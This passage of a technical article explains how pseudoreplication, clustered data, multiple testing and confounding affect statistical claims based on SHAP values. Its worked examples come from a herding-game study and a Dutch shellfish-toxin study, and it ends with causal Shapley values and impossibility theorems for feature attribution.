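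| Training data | Test data | Accuracy at 640 ms | Accuracy at 1,280 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Experts | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Novices | Novices | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Experts | Novices | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| Novices | Experts | 57.7% | 58.1% |

They describe accuracy across groups as near or below chance, but random guessing among five equally likely options would be right only 20% of the time.

To see how the networks differed, they computed DeepSHAP values with 200 training windows as background and ranked the features by their average values. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Between experts and novices, tau averaged 0.08 at 640 milliseconds, which means that the rankings agreed on the order of 54% of feature pairs on average. At 1,280 milliseconds, it averaged −0.09.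 Neither value differed significantly from zero.

Auletta and colleagues conclude that experts relied more than novices on their partner's position and on the direction in which the cows were moving. The rankings support the first claim, since the distance between the cows and the partner always ranked first for experts, while the distance between the cows and the player more often ranked first for novices. But the rankings contradict the second claim, because the direction of the predicted cow was a top-10 feature on average for novices and only a top-20 feature for experts.

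A tau near zero is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Many of the 48 features carry similar information, so two networks trained on different experts might also rank the features differently.

Another problem is that test windows can overlap with training windows. Auletta and colleagues pooled all trials in each group and drew both sets of windows from the pool at random. A trial lasted at most two minutes and had two players, so the 48 expert trials contain at most 11,520 non-overlapping one-second windows, counting each player's separately. The training set alone had 21,000 windows, so many of them must overlap with each other.

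The 95% accuracy therefore applies to new moments in familiar trials, not to new players. The expert network may have learned the habits of three pairs rather than expertise in general. Training it on two expert pairs and testing it on the third would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy also fell to about 50% in that test, the drop between experts and novices would not be evidence of a difference in expertise.

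### Pseudoreplication

Treating repeated measurements of the same unit as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates it with two rats drawn from a population whose true mean is 50, each measured ten times. A t-test on all 20 values gives a p-value of 0.0000003 for the hypothesis that the mean is 50. A test on the two rats' averages gives 0.29. Measuring the same two rats more often shows more precisely how they differ from 50 but provides no information about other rats.

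Lazic examined the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. He found pseudoreplication in 12% of them and suspected it in another 36%, which did not give enough information to be sure.

In an experiment, the unit is the smallest entity the researcher can assign to a treatment independently. Nobody assigned expertise in the herding study, but the same reasoning applies. Expertise belongs to the players, and partners react to each other, so the pair is the natural unit. The study then has three observations in one group and ten in the other.

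The right unit also depends on the population the claim is about. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* discusses an experiment in which each mouse receives two treatments twice. The four measurements share the mouse's genetics, age and environment, so treating them as independent can produce too many false positives if the researcher wants to learn about mice in general. This problem doesn't arise if the claim is about one particular mouse. Likewise, a coach who wants to know how three particular pairs play can treat their trials as the sample, while a psychologist studying expertise needs more pairs.

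### The cost of ignoring the units

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how similar observations from the same unit are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between units, so it is 0 if the unit makes no difference and 1 if all observations from a unit are identical. With $m$ observations per unit, the variance of a group's mean is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor called the design effect:

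$$DE = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean equally well. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. As an illustration, take 2,000 windows from three expert pairs, or about 667 per pair:

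| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 261 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 334 | 6 |
| 1 | 667 | 3 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the effective sample size 87% smaller than the apparent one. Adding windows hardly helps, because the effective sample size approaches the number of units divided by $\rho$ as the number of windows grows. With three pairs and a correlation of 0.1, it cannot exceed 30.

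Suppose experts and novices do not differ, and a researcher compares these 2,000 windows with 2,000 from ten novice pairs. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 in both groups, an ordinary test at the 5% level would give a significant result about three times in four. Lazic cites a false positive rate of 37% even for two groups of ten observations, with a correlation of 0.30 within each group.

An effective sample of 30 is somewhat less informative than 30 independent pairs, because the researcher must estimate the variation between pairs from only three pairs. A 95% confidence interval for the experts' mean extends 4.3 standard errors on either side when computed from the three pair averages, compared with about 2.0 when computed from 30 independent values.

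Sometimes there is no longer a record of which observations belong together. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* reports a survey of 536 people from 12 class sections, but the data were missing the labels showing who was in which section. The researchers calculated the design effect for a range of assumed correlations within sections and found effective sample sizes from 373 at a correlation of 0.01 to 100 at 0.10. This shows readers how fragile the p-values might be, though it doesn't correct them.

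### The shellfish samples

The Dutch shellfish study avoided one problem in the herding study by using separate years for training and testing. But its 144 test samples are not independent, because each has a 35-day window and the monitoring programme sampled twice a week in early summer. Two samples taken three days apart in the same subregion share 32 of their 35 days.

Samples from different places overlap too. Schoppema and colleagues used one weather station for all six subregions, so samples taken on the same day have identical sunshine and solar radiation series. In an additive model, they would also have identical SHAP values for these features. In the LSTM, the values can differ only because weather interacts with the water measurements. If the 15 contaminated samples came from five days, the U test would count 15 sunshine records where there were only five, and even those five could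 overlap.

All 15 contaminated test samples also come from 2023. If the weeks of that year's outbreak happened to be unusually sunny, all of them would have high sunshine values for the same reason. The days and subregions might provide enough separate observations to support a claim about 2023, but the year is a more appropriate unit for a claim about what precedes contamination in general. The test set contains only one year.

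The monitoring data cover eight years. A researcher could leave out one year at a time, train the model on the others, and compute the difference in mean SHAP values between contaminated and clean samples in the omitted year. If there were no systematic difference, positive and negative results would be equally likely. Eight differences with the same sign would give a two-sided p-value of 2/256, or 0.008, although the eight models would share most of their training data. At least six years would need to contain contaminated samples for the p-value to fall below 0.05, because five matching signs would give 0.06.

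### Tests that account for the units

The simplest remedy is to calculate one number per unit, such as the average SHAP value of a feature over all of a pair's windows, and apply an ordinary test to those numbers. For the herding study, this would be a U test of three values against ten. This approach gives a pair with 100 windows the same weight as one with 1,000. A mixed-effects model can weight pairs differently by estimating the variation between and within them, but three pairs are too few to estimate the between-pair variation well.

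Rank tests for clustered data keep the individual observations but account for the units, or clusters, they come from. *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2017) describes two main approaches. In one of them, Rosner, Glynn and Lee's 2003 test ranks all observations together, adds up the ranks in each cluster, and compares the sums between groups by reassigning whole clusters.

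Take the eight SHAP values from the earlier U test, for which the p-value was 0.20, and suppose they come from four recordings:

| Recording | Group | SHAP values | Ranks | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.05, 0.12 | 3, 5 | 8 |
| 2 | A | 0.20, 0.31 | 7, 8 | 15 |
| 3 | B | −0.10, −0.02 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 4 | B | 0.08, 0.15 | 4, 6 | 10 |

Group A's rank sum is 23, compared with 18 expected by chance. There are six ways to assign two of the four recordings to group A, and four of them give a sum at least as far from 18 as 23 is. The p-value is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, and with four recordings it could not have been below 0.33.

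This test assumes that the observations within a cluster are interchangeable and equally correlated in both groups. It also compares only clusters of the same size. If every expert pair had 700 windows and every novice pair had 200, the test could not compare them, so the researcher would first have to draw the same number of windows from each pair.

Datta and Satten's test from 2005 handles unequal sizes. It draws one observation at random from each cluster, computes the rank-sum statistic, and averages the result over all possible draws. A formula gives this average directly. When each cluster belongs to a single group, the corresponding estimate of the probability of superiority is

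$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{k_A k_B}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B}\hat\theta_{ij}$$

where $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the numbers of clusters in the two groups, and $\hat\theta_{ij}$ is the probability of superiority between clusters $i$ and $j$. Every cluster has the same weight, whatever its size.

The choice of weights can reverse a result. Suppose every SHAP value in group B is zero. Group A has one recording with 900 windows, all at 0.1, and two recordings with 50 windows each, all at −0.1. The probability of superiority is 0.90 for a window drawn at random from all of group A's windows, but 0.33 for a recording drawn at random, because each recording then has equal weight. This matters in the herding game because the data from each trial end when all the cows are in the central area, so slower pairs produce more windows per trial.

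In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, with 20 or 50 clusters per group and at most ten observations per cluster, both tests had error rates close to 5%. The two tests can still give different results on real data. When Jiang and colleagues compared the severity of an eye disease between patients with and without a rare gene variant, using 224 eyes from 121 patients, the p-value was 0.065 with the first test and 0.006 with the second.

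Both tests have the null hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. *A General Framework for the Multiple Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Dependent Replicates* (Sprünken, Mertens and Konietschke, 2024) instead presents a method for testing whether the groups have equal relative effects, a generalisation of the probability of superiority. The method allows unequal spread, much as the Brunner-Munzel test does for independent data. It also gives confidence intervals and lets the researcher choose how to weight the clusters.

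### Reassigning whole pairs

A permutation test can apply the same principle to any statistic, including Kendall's tau. There are 286 ways to choose which three of the 13 herding pairs count as experts. For each one, a researcher would train two networks, compute SHAP values and calculate tau between their rankings. The p-value is the share of arrangements in which tau is at least as low as for the real experts and novices. The 286 tau values would also provide the missing comparison, because they show how much the rankings differ between arbitrary groups of players.

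Moving a pair from one group to the other changes the training data of both networks, so both must be retrained for each arrangement. Testing all 286 arrangements would mean training 572 networks for each prediction horizon. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) note in *Multi-level block permutation* that a random subset of arrangements can be sufficient. With 99 random arrangements plus the real one, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

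Winkler and colleagues also require interchangeable blocks to have the same size and internal dependence. The expert pairs contributed 16 trials each on average and the novice pairs four, so a researcher would first have to select four trials from each expert pair. Using a single network trained on other players would greatly reduce the computation, because the SHAP values of the 13 pairs would stay fixed and only the group labels would change.

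### A single long series

Sometimes each group is one long series, such as a sensor's readings before or after a repair. There are then no separate units to reassign, and shuffling individual time steps would destroy the correlation between neighbouring values. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) warns that such dependence can severely inflate a permutation test's false positive rate, even in very large samples.

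If the correlation between successive values is $r$ and falls by the same factor with each further step, $n$ values are worth about

$$n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 time steps are worth about 53. Overlapping windows create correlation even when the original values are independent. If a feature's signed total is a simple sum over 35 days, and a new window starts every day, the totals from 1,000 windows are worth only about 29 independent ones.

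Block methods divide the series into stretches longer than the correlation lasts, then resample or rearrange whole stretches. Blocks that are too short break up the dependence, while overly long ones leave only a few to work with. *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (Hounyo and Kim, 2025) compares the means of two series without choosing blocks. It estimates the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the covariances between values one step apart, two steps apart, and so on. It then uses a t-test with degrees of freedom adjusted for the uncertainty in that estimate.

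These methods can show that a sensor's SHAP values changed after a repair, but not that repairs have the same effect on other sensors.

### Cross-validation folds

Some researchers compute a difference in SHAP values in each cross-validation fold and run a t-test on the results. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their data, so the five differences are not independent. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction that many researchers use in this situation. It replaces the factor $1/k$ in the variance of the average over $k$ folds with

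$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}$$

For five folds, the factor rises from 0.20 to 0.45, which makes the standard error 50% larger. The correction is approximate and assumes that the samples are independent. If windows from the same person appear in different folds, the researcher has to put all of that person's windows in the same fold before applying the correction.

Drawing more test sets from the same trials does not add independent observations either. Auletta and colleagues used paired t-tests over 12 test sets to compare accuracy within and across groups, and got p-values below 0.01. More test sets would lower those p-values further, even though the number of players would stay the same.

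### Many features and time steps

If a researcher tested every cell of the herding study's grid, 48 features by 25 steps, that would be 1,200 tests. At the 5% level, about 60 would be significant even if the groups did not differ at all. The usual corrections can give quite different answers. Suppose five tests have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
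|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, if the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. SHAP values may not meet this condition, because efficiency fixes their sum, so a higher value for one feature can mean a lower value for another.

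With few units, these corrections can make significance impossible. An exact two-sided U test of three pairs against ten cannot give a p-value below 2/286, or 0.007, so a Bonferroni correction for eight or more tests rules out a significant result regardless of the data. With 1,200 tests, Benjamini-Hochberg would require at least 168 cells to reach that minimum.

A permutation test based on the most extreme statistic avoids this limit. For each reassignment of the pairs, the researcher recomputes the statistic for all 1,200 cells and keeps only the largest absolute value. A cell's corrected p-value is the share of arrangements in which this maximum is at least as large as the absolute value of the cell's own statistic. The smallest possible p-value is 1/286, or 0.003, however many cells there are. Including neighbouring time steps with nearly identical SHAP values barely raises the corrected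 p-values, because their statistics rise and fall together in every arrangement.

Winkler and colleagues note that the method needs a statistic whose distribution under the null hypothesis does not depend on unknown variances. Otherwise the noisiest cells could determine the maximum. The usual solution is to divide each difference by its standard error. Another option is to sum each feature's SHAP values over time first, which reduces 1,200 tests to 48 but makes it impossible to tell when the difference occurs.

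### Large samples and small differences

Even with truly independent observations, a large enough sample makes almost any difference significant. For two groups of equal size, a U test at the 5% level requires approximately the following probability of superiority:

| Independent observations per group | Smallest significant probability of superiority |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.525 |
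| 6,000 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.5025 |

Auletta and colleagues computed SHAP values for 6,000 windows per network. If these windows were treated as independent, a feature would count as significant even if its SHAP value was higher for experts in only 51% of expert-novice comparisons. A difference that small could easily be due to chance with 13 pairs, whereas with 6,000 independent players in each group it could be real but too small to matter, as with some of the age bands in Patel's census data.

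A p-value needs an effect size beside it, such as the probability of superiority or the difference in mean SHAP values. A difference of 0.002 in predicted probability rarely matters, even with a p-value below 0.001. Either effect size needs a confidence interval based on the independent units.

Lazic recommends reporting the sample size, degrees of freedom, test statistic and exact p-value so that readers can detect pseudoreplication. For SHAP values from a sequence model, reporting the number of units and the number of windows per unit is equally important.

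The effect size also depends on the unit. Suppose the mean SHAP value is higher for experts than for novices by half a standard deviation of the individual windows, and the intraclass correlation is 0.1. If the values are normally distributed, a random expert window has a higher value than a random novice window 64% of the time. Averaging hundreds of windows per pair removes most of the variation within pairs, so a random expert pair has a higher average than a random novice pair 87% of the time. Both percentages come from the same data, so a paper that reports either one has to state whether it compares windows or pairs.

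## Can a difference in SHAP values be evidence of a cause?

Counting the right units makes a p-value more trustworthy, but the p-value still only measures how easily chance could explain a difference in SHAP values. If sunshine had higher SHAP values in contaminated samples in each of 50 years, chance could hardly explain the difference, but it would still be unclear whether sunshine contaminates shellfish.

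### Three claims

A sentence such as "temperature matters" can make any of three claims:

| Claim about | Example | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Changing the temperature entered into the model changes its prediction | Run the model with another temperature |
| Association | Contaminated samples tend to come from warmer water | Compare the temperatures of contaminated and clean samples |
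| Cause | Warming the water would change how many shellfish become contaminated | Warm the water |

A feature can affect a model's prediction even if it has no association with the outcome on its own. Suppose an algae sensor reads too high when its battery is full, and a model that predicts contamination uses the battery voltage to subtract this error. Changing the voltage entered into the model changes the prediction, although voltage on its own has no association with contamination.

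A significant difference in a feature's marginal SHAP values supports the claim that the model uses the feature, because a feature that the model ignores has a marginal SHAP value of zero in every sample. If the groups are contaminated and clean samples, the difference also indicates that contamination is associated with the model's inputs, though not always with that feature alone.

A difference in SHAP values between groups does not show whether the feature causes the outcome. SHAP values are calculated from only a trained model and some inputs. The model and inputs could be the same whether the feature influences the outcome, the outcome influences the feature, or something else influences both.

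### A confounding example

Suppose a bacterium that breeds only in summer produces most of the toxin, and light has no effect on the bacterium or the shellfish. A researcher has 500 summer samples from days with 16 hours of light and 500 winter samples from days with 8 hours. Contamination affects 20% of the summer samples and 2% of the winter ones. A model whose only input is day length learns to predict 0.20 for long days and 0.02 for short ones. With all the samples as background, the baseline is 0.11, which gives these SHAP values:

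| Season | Day length | SHAP value | Contaminated samples | Clean samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 16 hours | +0.09 | 100 | 400 |
| Winter | 8 hours | −0.09 | 10 | 490 |

Day length has a positive SHAP value in 91% of the contaminated samples and 45% of the clean ones. The probability of superiority is 0.73, and a U test gives a p-value below $10^{-18}$. The model uses day length, which is associated with contamination.

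Suppose a shellfish farmer installs lamps that give the beds 16 hours of light in winter. The model's prediction for those beds rises from 0.02 to 0.20, but contamination stays at 2%. Season is a confounder because it determines both day length and the amount of toxin.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. $E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average outcome among samples in which the feature happens to be $x$, while $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the average outcome if someone sets the feature to $x$ in every sample. In the example,

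$$E[Y \mid X = 16] = 0.20, \qquad E[Y \mid do(X = 16)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.02) = 0.11$$

Setting the day length to 8 hours also gives 0.11, so the causal effect is zero.

Collecting more samples of the same kind would only make the p-value smaller. Adding season to the model would not help either, because every summer sample has long days and every winter sample has short ones, so the data can't be used to separate the effect of light from that of season.

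### Shared credit, intermediate steps and reversed causes

Correlated features can share credit in ways that don't reflect their effects. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, whose features each have a mean of zero, and the sample (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent, their SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.8, their conditional SHAP values become 2.4 and 2.6, although the model hasn't changed.

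Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. The model did not use body mass index, so the marginal SHAP value for body mass index was zero. Its conditional SHAP value was not zero, because body mass index correlates with the features the model did use. A difference in the conditional SHAP values for body mass index between people who died and people who survived would therefore not support even the claim about the model.

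A real cause can also have SHAP values that don't differ between groups. Suppose light helps algae grow, the algae produce the toxin, and a model's inputs include both light and the amount of algae. The model can predict accurately from the amount of algae without using light. The marginal SHAP values of light are then zero in both groups, although shading the beds would reduce contamination.

A feature may also be an effect of the outcome. Suppose 10% of samples are contaminated, and the authorities have closed 90% of the contaminated shellfish beds and 5% of the clean ones. A model whose only feature is whether a bed is closed would predict a 0.67 probability of contamination for closed beds and 0.01 for open ones. The mean SHAP value of closure would be 0.50 in contaminated samples and −0.06 in clean ones. This difference is very large even though closing a bed doesn't contaminate its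 shellfish.

Even the sign of a SHAP value can be misleading. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (Watson, 2021) describes a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care improved their chances of survival. In such a model, asthma would tend to have a negative SHAP value for risk, but withholding intensive care because of that value could be fatal.

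### "Potential drivers" of contamination

In the abstract of the Dutch shellfish study, Schoppema and colleagues call day length and solar radiation "potential drivers" of contamination. Near the end of the paper, they write that their method "identifies correlative relationships", which is accurate. The word "potential" makes the claim in the abstract defensible as a hypothesis, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily take it as a finding.

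Schoppema and colleagues caution that a confounder might explain the importance of chloride and salinity, since rain, evaporation and the opening of sluices all affect them. Incoming fresh water can also carry nutrients that help the suspected source of the toxin grow. The researchers also note that days of similar length in the second half of the year are not associated with the toxin, so day length alone cannot explain the outbreaks. They suggest that chloride, salinity and temperature may account for the difference.

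Another possible explanation for the model's use of sunrise and sunset times is that they indicate the time of year. A day in mid-May is about as long as one in late July, but days are getting longer in May and shorter in July, so a 35-day series of sunrise times practically identifies the date. Anything that happens at the same time each year, such as spawning or a bloom of algae, could then give these features large SHAP values.

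Schoppema and colleagues also offer a biological argument. Earlier research found that most bacteria, phytoplankton and worms are more active in stronger light, which would fit the theory that the toxin comes from an organism outside the shellfish. An effect of light is plausible because of this biological evidence, not because of the U test.

### From a network to a player's decisions

In the herding study, the causal claim is about people's minds. Auletta and colleagues conclude that experts relied more than novices on certain information, but their SHAP values describe networks trained to predict the players' choices. They acknowledge that the conclusion rests on two assumptions that future work needs to validate:

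- The network's inputs include the information that players actually use.
- The way the network weights its inputs to make a prediction matches the way players turn information into a decision.

The first assumption would fail if players relied on something outside the 48 features, such as a plan they had agreed on before the game. The second is harder to defend because many of the features are correlated. A player might base a choice on which cow is closest to the partner, while the network predicts the same choice from other distances and angles. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the network's prediction would be correct either way.

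Cause and effect may even be reversed in one of the study's findings. Speed and acceleration ranked higher for novices than for experts, especially when the network predicted that a player would not be herding any cow. About 30% of novices' moves from one cow to the next took longer than 640 milliseconds. A novice could therefore already be moving when the network's input ended and still be moving at the time of the prediction. Auletta and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned this pattern, in which case the speed resulted from a decision rather than informing it.

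An experiment could test their main conclusion. If experts rely more than novices on their partner's position, hiding the partner on the screen for a few seconds should change experts' choices more.

### Causal about the inputs, or about the world?

Some researchers do describe SHAP values as causal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a feature of an object, such as the temperature of the water, from the number entered into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, but someone can change the number without touching the water. The other inputs then keep their usual distribution, so

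$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

where $X_S$ stands for the inputs in coalition $S$ and $X_{\bar S}$ for the rest. The right-hand side is what marginal SHAP uses as $v(S)$. Marginal SHAP therefore measures the causal effects of inputs on the algorithm's output, while conditional SHAP mixes in correlations between inputs.

Janzing and colleagues say they are not describing causal relations between features in the real world, where the outcome may even cause the features. In the day-length example, their argument supports the claim that entering 16 hours instead of 8 raises the prediction by 0.18, but it doesn't support any claim about lamps.

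Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP values are right for every purpose, and that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. They use a bank's loan model as an example of the first case. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked by marginal values, because conditional values sometimes gave credit to features that barely affected the prediction.

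Their other example comes from biology, where the goal is to find the features that really matter. When the model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep only a few of several correlated features, conditional SHAP recovered more of the true features than marginal SHAP did. Being true to the data does not establish a cause, though, because conditional SHAP uses only the joint distribution of the features, which can be the same whether season affects temperature or temperature affects season.

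### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that marginal SHAP misses root causes. A gene that acts only through a later stage of disease may get no credit if the model also knows the stage. They therefore define the value of a coalition as the average prediction after an intervention on the features themselves:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

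Unlike in Janzing and colleagues' version, an intervention on one feature can change others. Setting the season to winter, for example, lowers the temperature.

Suppose a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, adding 100 rentals for each degree above the yearly average of 15°C. Winter days average 7°C. On a winter day of 13°C, the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than average, and the methods divide this shortfall as follows:

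| Type of SHAP value | Assumption about season and temperature | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None | 0 | −200 |
| Conditional | None | −400 | +200 |
| Causal | Season affects temperature | −400 | +200 |
| Causal | A hidden cause affects both | 0 | −200 |
| Asymmetric | Season comes before temperature | −800 | +600 |

If season affects temperature, setting the season to winter lowers the average temperature by 8 degrees and the prediction by 800. Causal Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added, so season receives half of this effect. The value for temperature is positive because 13°C is warm for winter. On a 13°C day in autumn, when the average is 16°C, the causal values would be +50 for season and −250 for temperature.

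The marginal SHAP value of temperature is the same on both days, so a test that compared winter and autumn days at 13°C would find no difference in the marginal values but a large difference in the causal values. The model and its predictions are the same for both kinds of value.

Heskes and colleagues found the same pattern in real rental data from Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal SHAP explanations were nearly the same for both days. The causal Shapley explanations included both season and temperature and differed between the two days.

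Ideally, the researcher would have a complete causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Since that is rarely available, Heskes and colleagues use a partial ordering:

1. Sort the features into groups, with causes before effects.
2. For each group of correlated features, decide whether they influence one another or share a hidden cause.
3. Keep the sample's values for the features in the coalition, and draw the others one group at a time, given the values in earlier groups. If the features in a group influence one another, the draw also depends on the group's known values. If they share a hidden cause, it does not, because setting one effect of a common cause leaves the others unchanged.
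4. Average the model's output over many draws to get $v(S)$, then apply the Shapley formula.

The causal order used for the rental data was the long-term trend, then season, then the weather, and the weather variables were assumed to influence one another. The data alone cannot confirm such choices, because different causal structures can produce the same correlations.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

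Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed the values used in the cancer study, which count only orders that put known causes before their effects. They combine this restriction with conditional SHAP. van de Wiel and colleagues make the calculation faster by counting coalitions instead of orders. In the three orders that put genes (G) before tumour stage (D), with one other feature (C), stage joins after G alone once and after both G and C twice. Its value is therefore

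$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[v(\{G, D\}) - v(\{G\})\bigr] + \tfrac{2}{3}\bigl[v(\{G, C, D\}) - v(\{G, C\})\bigr]$$

van de Wiel and colleagues use conditional SHAP here because marginal SHAP ignores the very dependence through which genes would act on stage.

To use the method, a researcher only needs to know which features come first. But if two features share a hidden cause and neither comes first, the method can credit one that has no effect on the other or on the prediction. It can also be unstable. Heskes and colleagues describe a model with two yes-or-no features that predicts 1 if exactly one is "yes" and 0 otherwise. When the prediction is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.25. If the researcher declares that the first feature precedes the second, their values become 0 and 0.5, even if the first has no influence on the second.

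For a sequence model, time provides part of the ordering, since today's temperature cannot affect last week's, but it does not order features measured on the same day. Asymmetric values based on this ordering would also tend to credit the earliest days for everything they help to predict about later days.

The debate continues, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues in its subtitle that "Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context". Janzing and colleagues' approach remains the simpler choice for explaining an algorithm, because it requires no causal knowledge about the world.

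### What a causal ordering leaves out

Causal Shapley values still explain the model's prediction rather than the outcome. Their value function is $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, whereas a causal claim about the outcome concerns $E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. A researcher can rely on the two being equal only if the model correctly predicts the average outcome, nothing outside the model influences both the features and the outcome, and no feature is an effect of the outcome.

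The day-length example violates the second condition. The model has only one input, so there is nothing to order, and the causal Shapley values are still +0.09 and −0.09. A U test on them would give the same tiny p-value.

Applied researchers can easily overlook this gap. In *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19*, Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022) computed causal Shapley values for models of infection rates in US counties. They describe the share of non-white residents, population density and commuting time as the main causes of spread in the East Coast states early in the pandemic.

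Banerjee and colleagues call the choice of causal ordering "quite subjective" and try several. One ordering has the share of non-white residents influencing employment, and another has the reverse. They also shuffle the groups in one ordering 20 times and find that the three most important features change little, which they present as evidence of robustness.

The check shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one ordering. But if contradictory causal assumptions lead to the same ranking, the ranking must come mostly from the associations in the data. Changing the order of the included features also cannot reveal the effect of an omitted one. If counties with more non-white residents also had more people in jobs that they could not do from home, and the model lacked a good measure of such jobs, every ordering could give the same misleading result.

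### The impossibility theorems

SHAP values are limited even as evidence about the model itself. One might want to know, for example, whether a slightly higher temperature would raise a sample's predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many types of model, a SHAP value alone cannot answer such questions about small changes to one sample more reliably than a guess.

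A model with one feature shows why. Suppose a sample has a temperature of 16°C, and half the background samples are at 10°C and half at 22°C. Two models make these predictions, with straight lines between the points:

| Temperature | 10°C | 15°C | 16°C | 17°C | 22°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both models have a baseline of 0.3, so temperature has a SHAP value of 0.2 in both. But one more degree raises the prediction in model A and lowers it in model B. Changing model A's prediction at 22°C from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise the baseline to 0.5 and reduce the SHAP value to zero, even though its predictions near 16°C would not change.

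The theorem generalises this. For any local behaviour and any SHAP value, there is a model that has both. Now take any rule that uses the SHAP value to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the lowest among models with the second. The theorem states that

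$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can beat it in the worst case.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are linear and have the efficiency property. Linear here means that in an additive model, a feature's attribution depends only on its own term. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem also requires a type of model flexible enough to include functions like those in the table, such as neural networks of moderate size, and some of the background must lie outside the range of the small change.

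A worst-case result might not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, they proved that the sign of the SHAP value disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing the feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

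Some cases escape the theorem. For a linear model, SHAP values and the background averages reveal the coefficients exactly, which helps to explain why marginal SHAP worked well for Chen and colleagues' loan model. For extremely small changes, the gradient gives the right answer. A researcher can also run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, $n$ random checks within a distance $\delta$ detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of

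$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five checks detect the change 92% of the time. The number of checks needed grows quickly when several features can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also shows that attributions to groups of features can avoid the problem.

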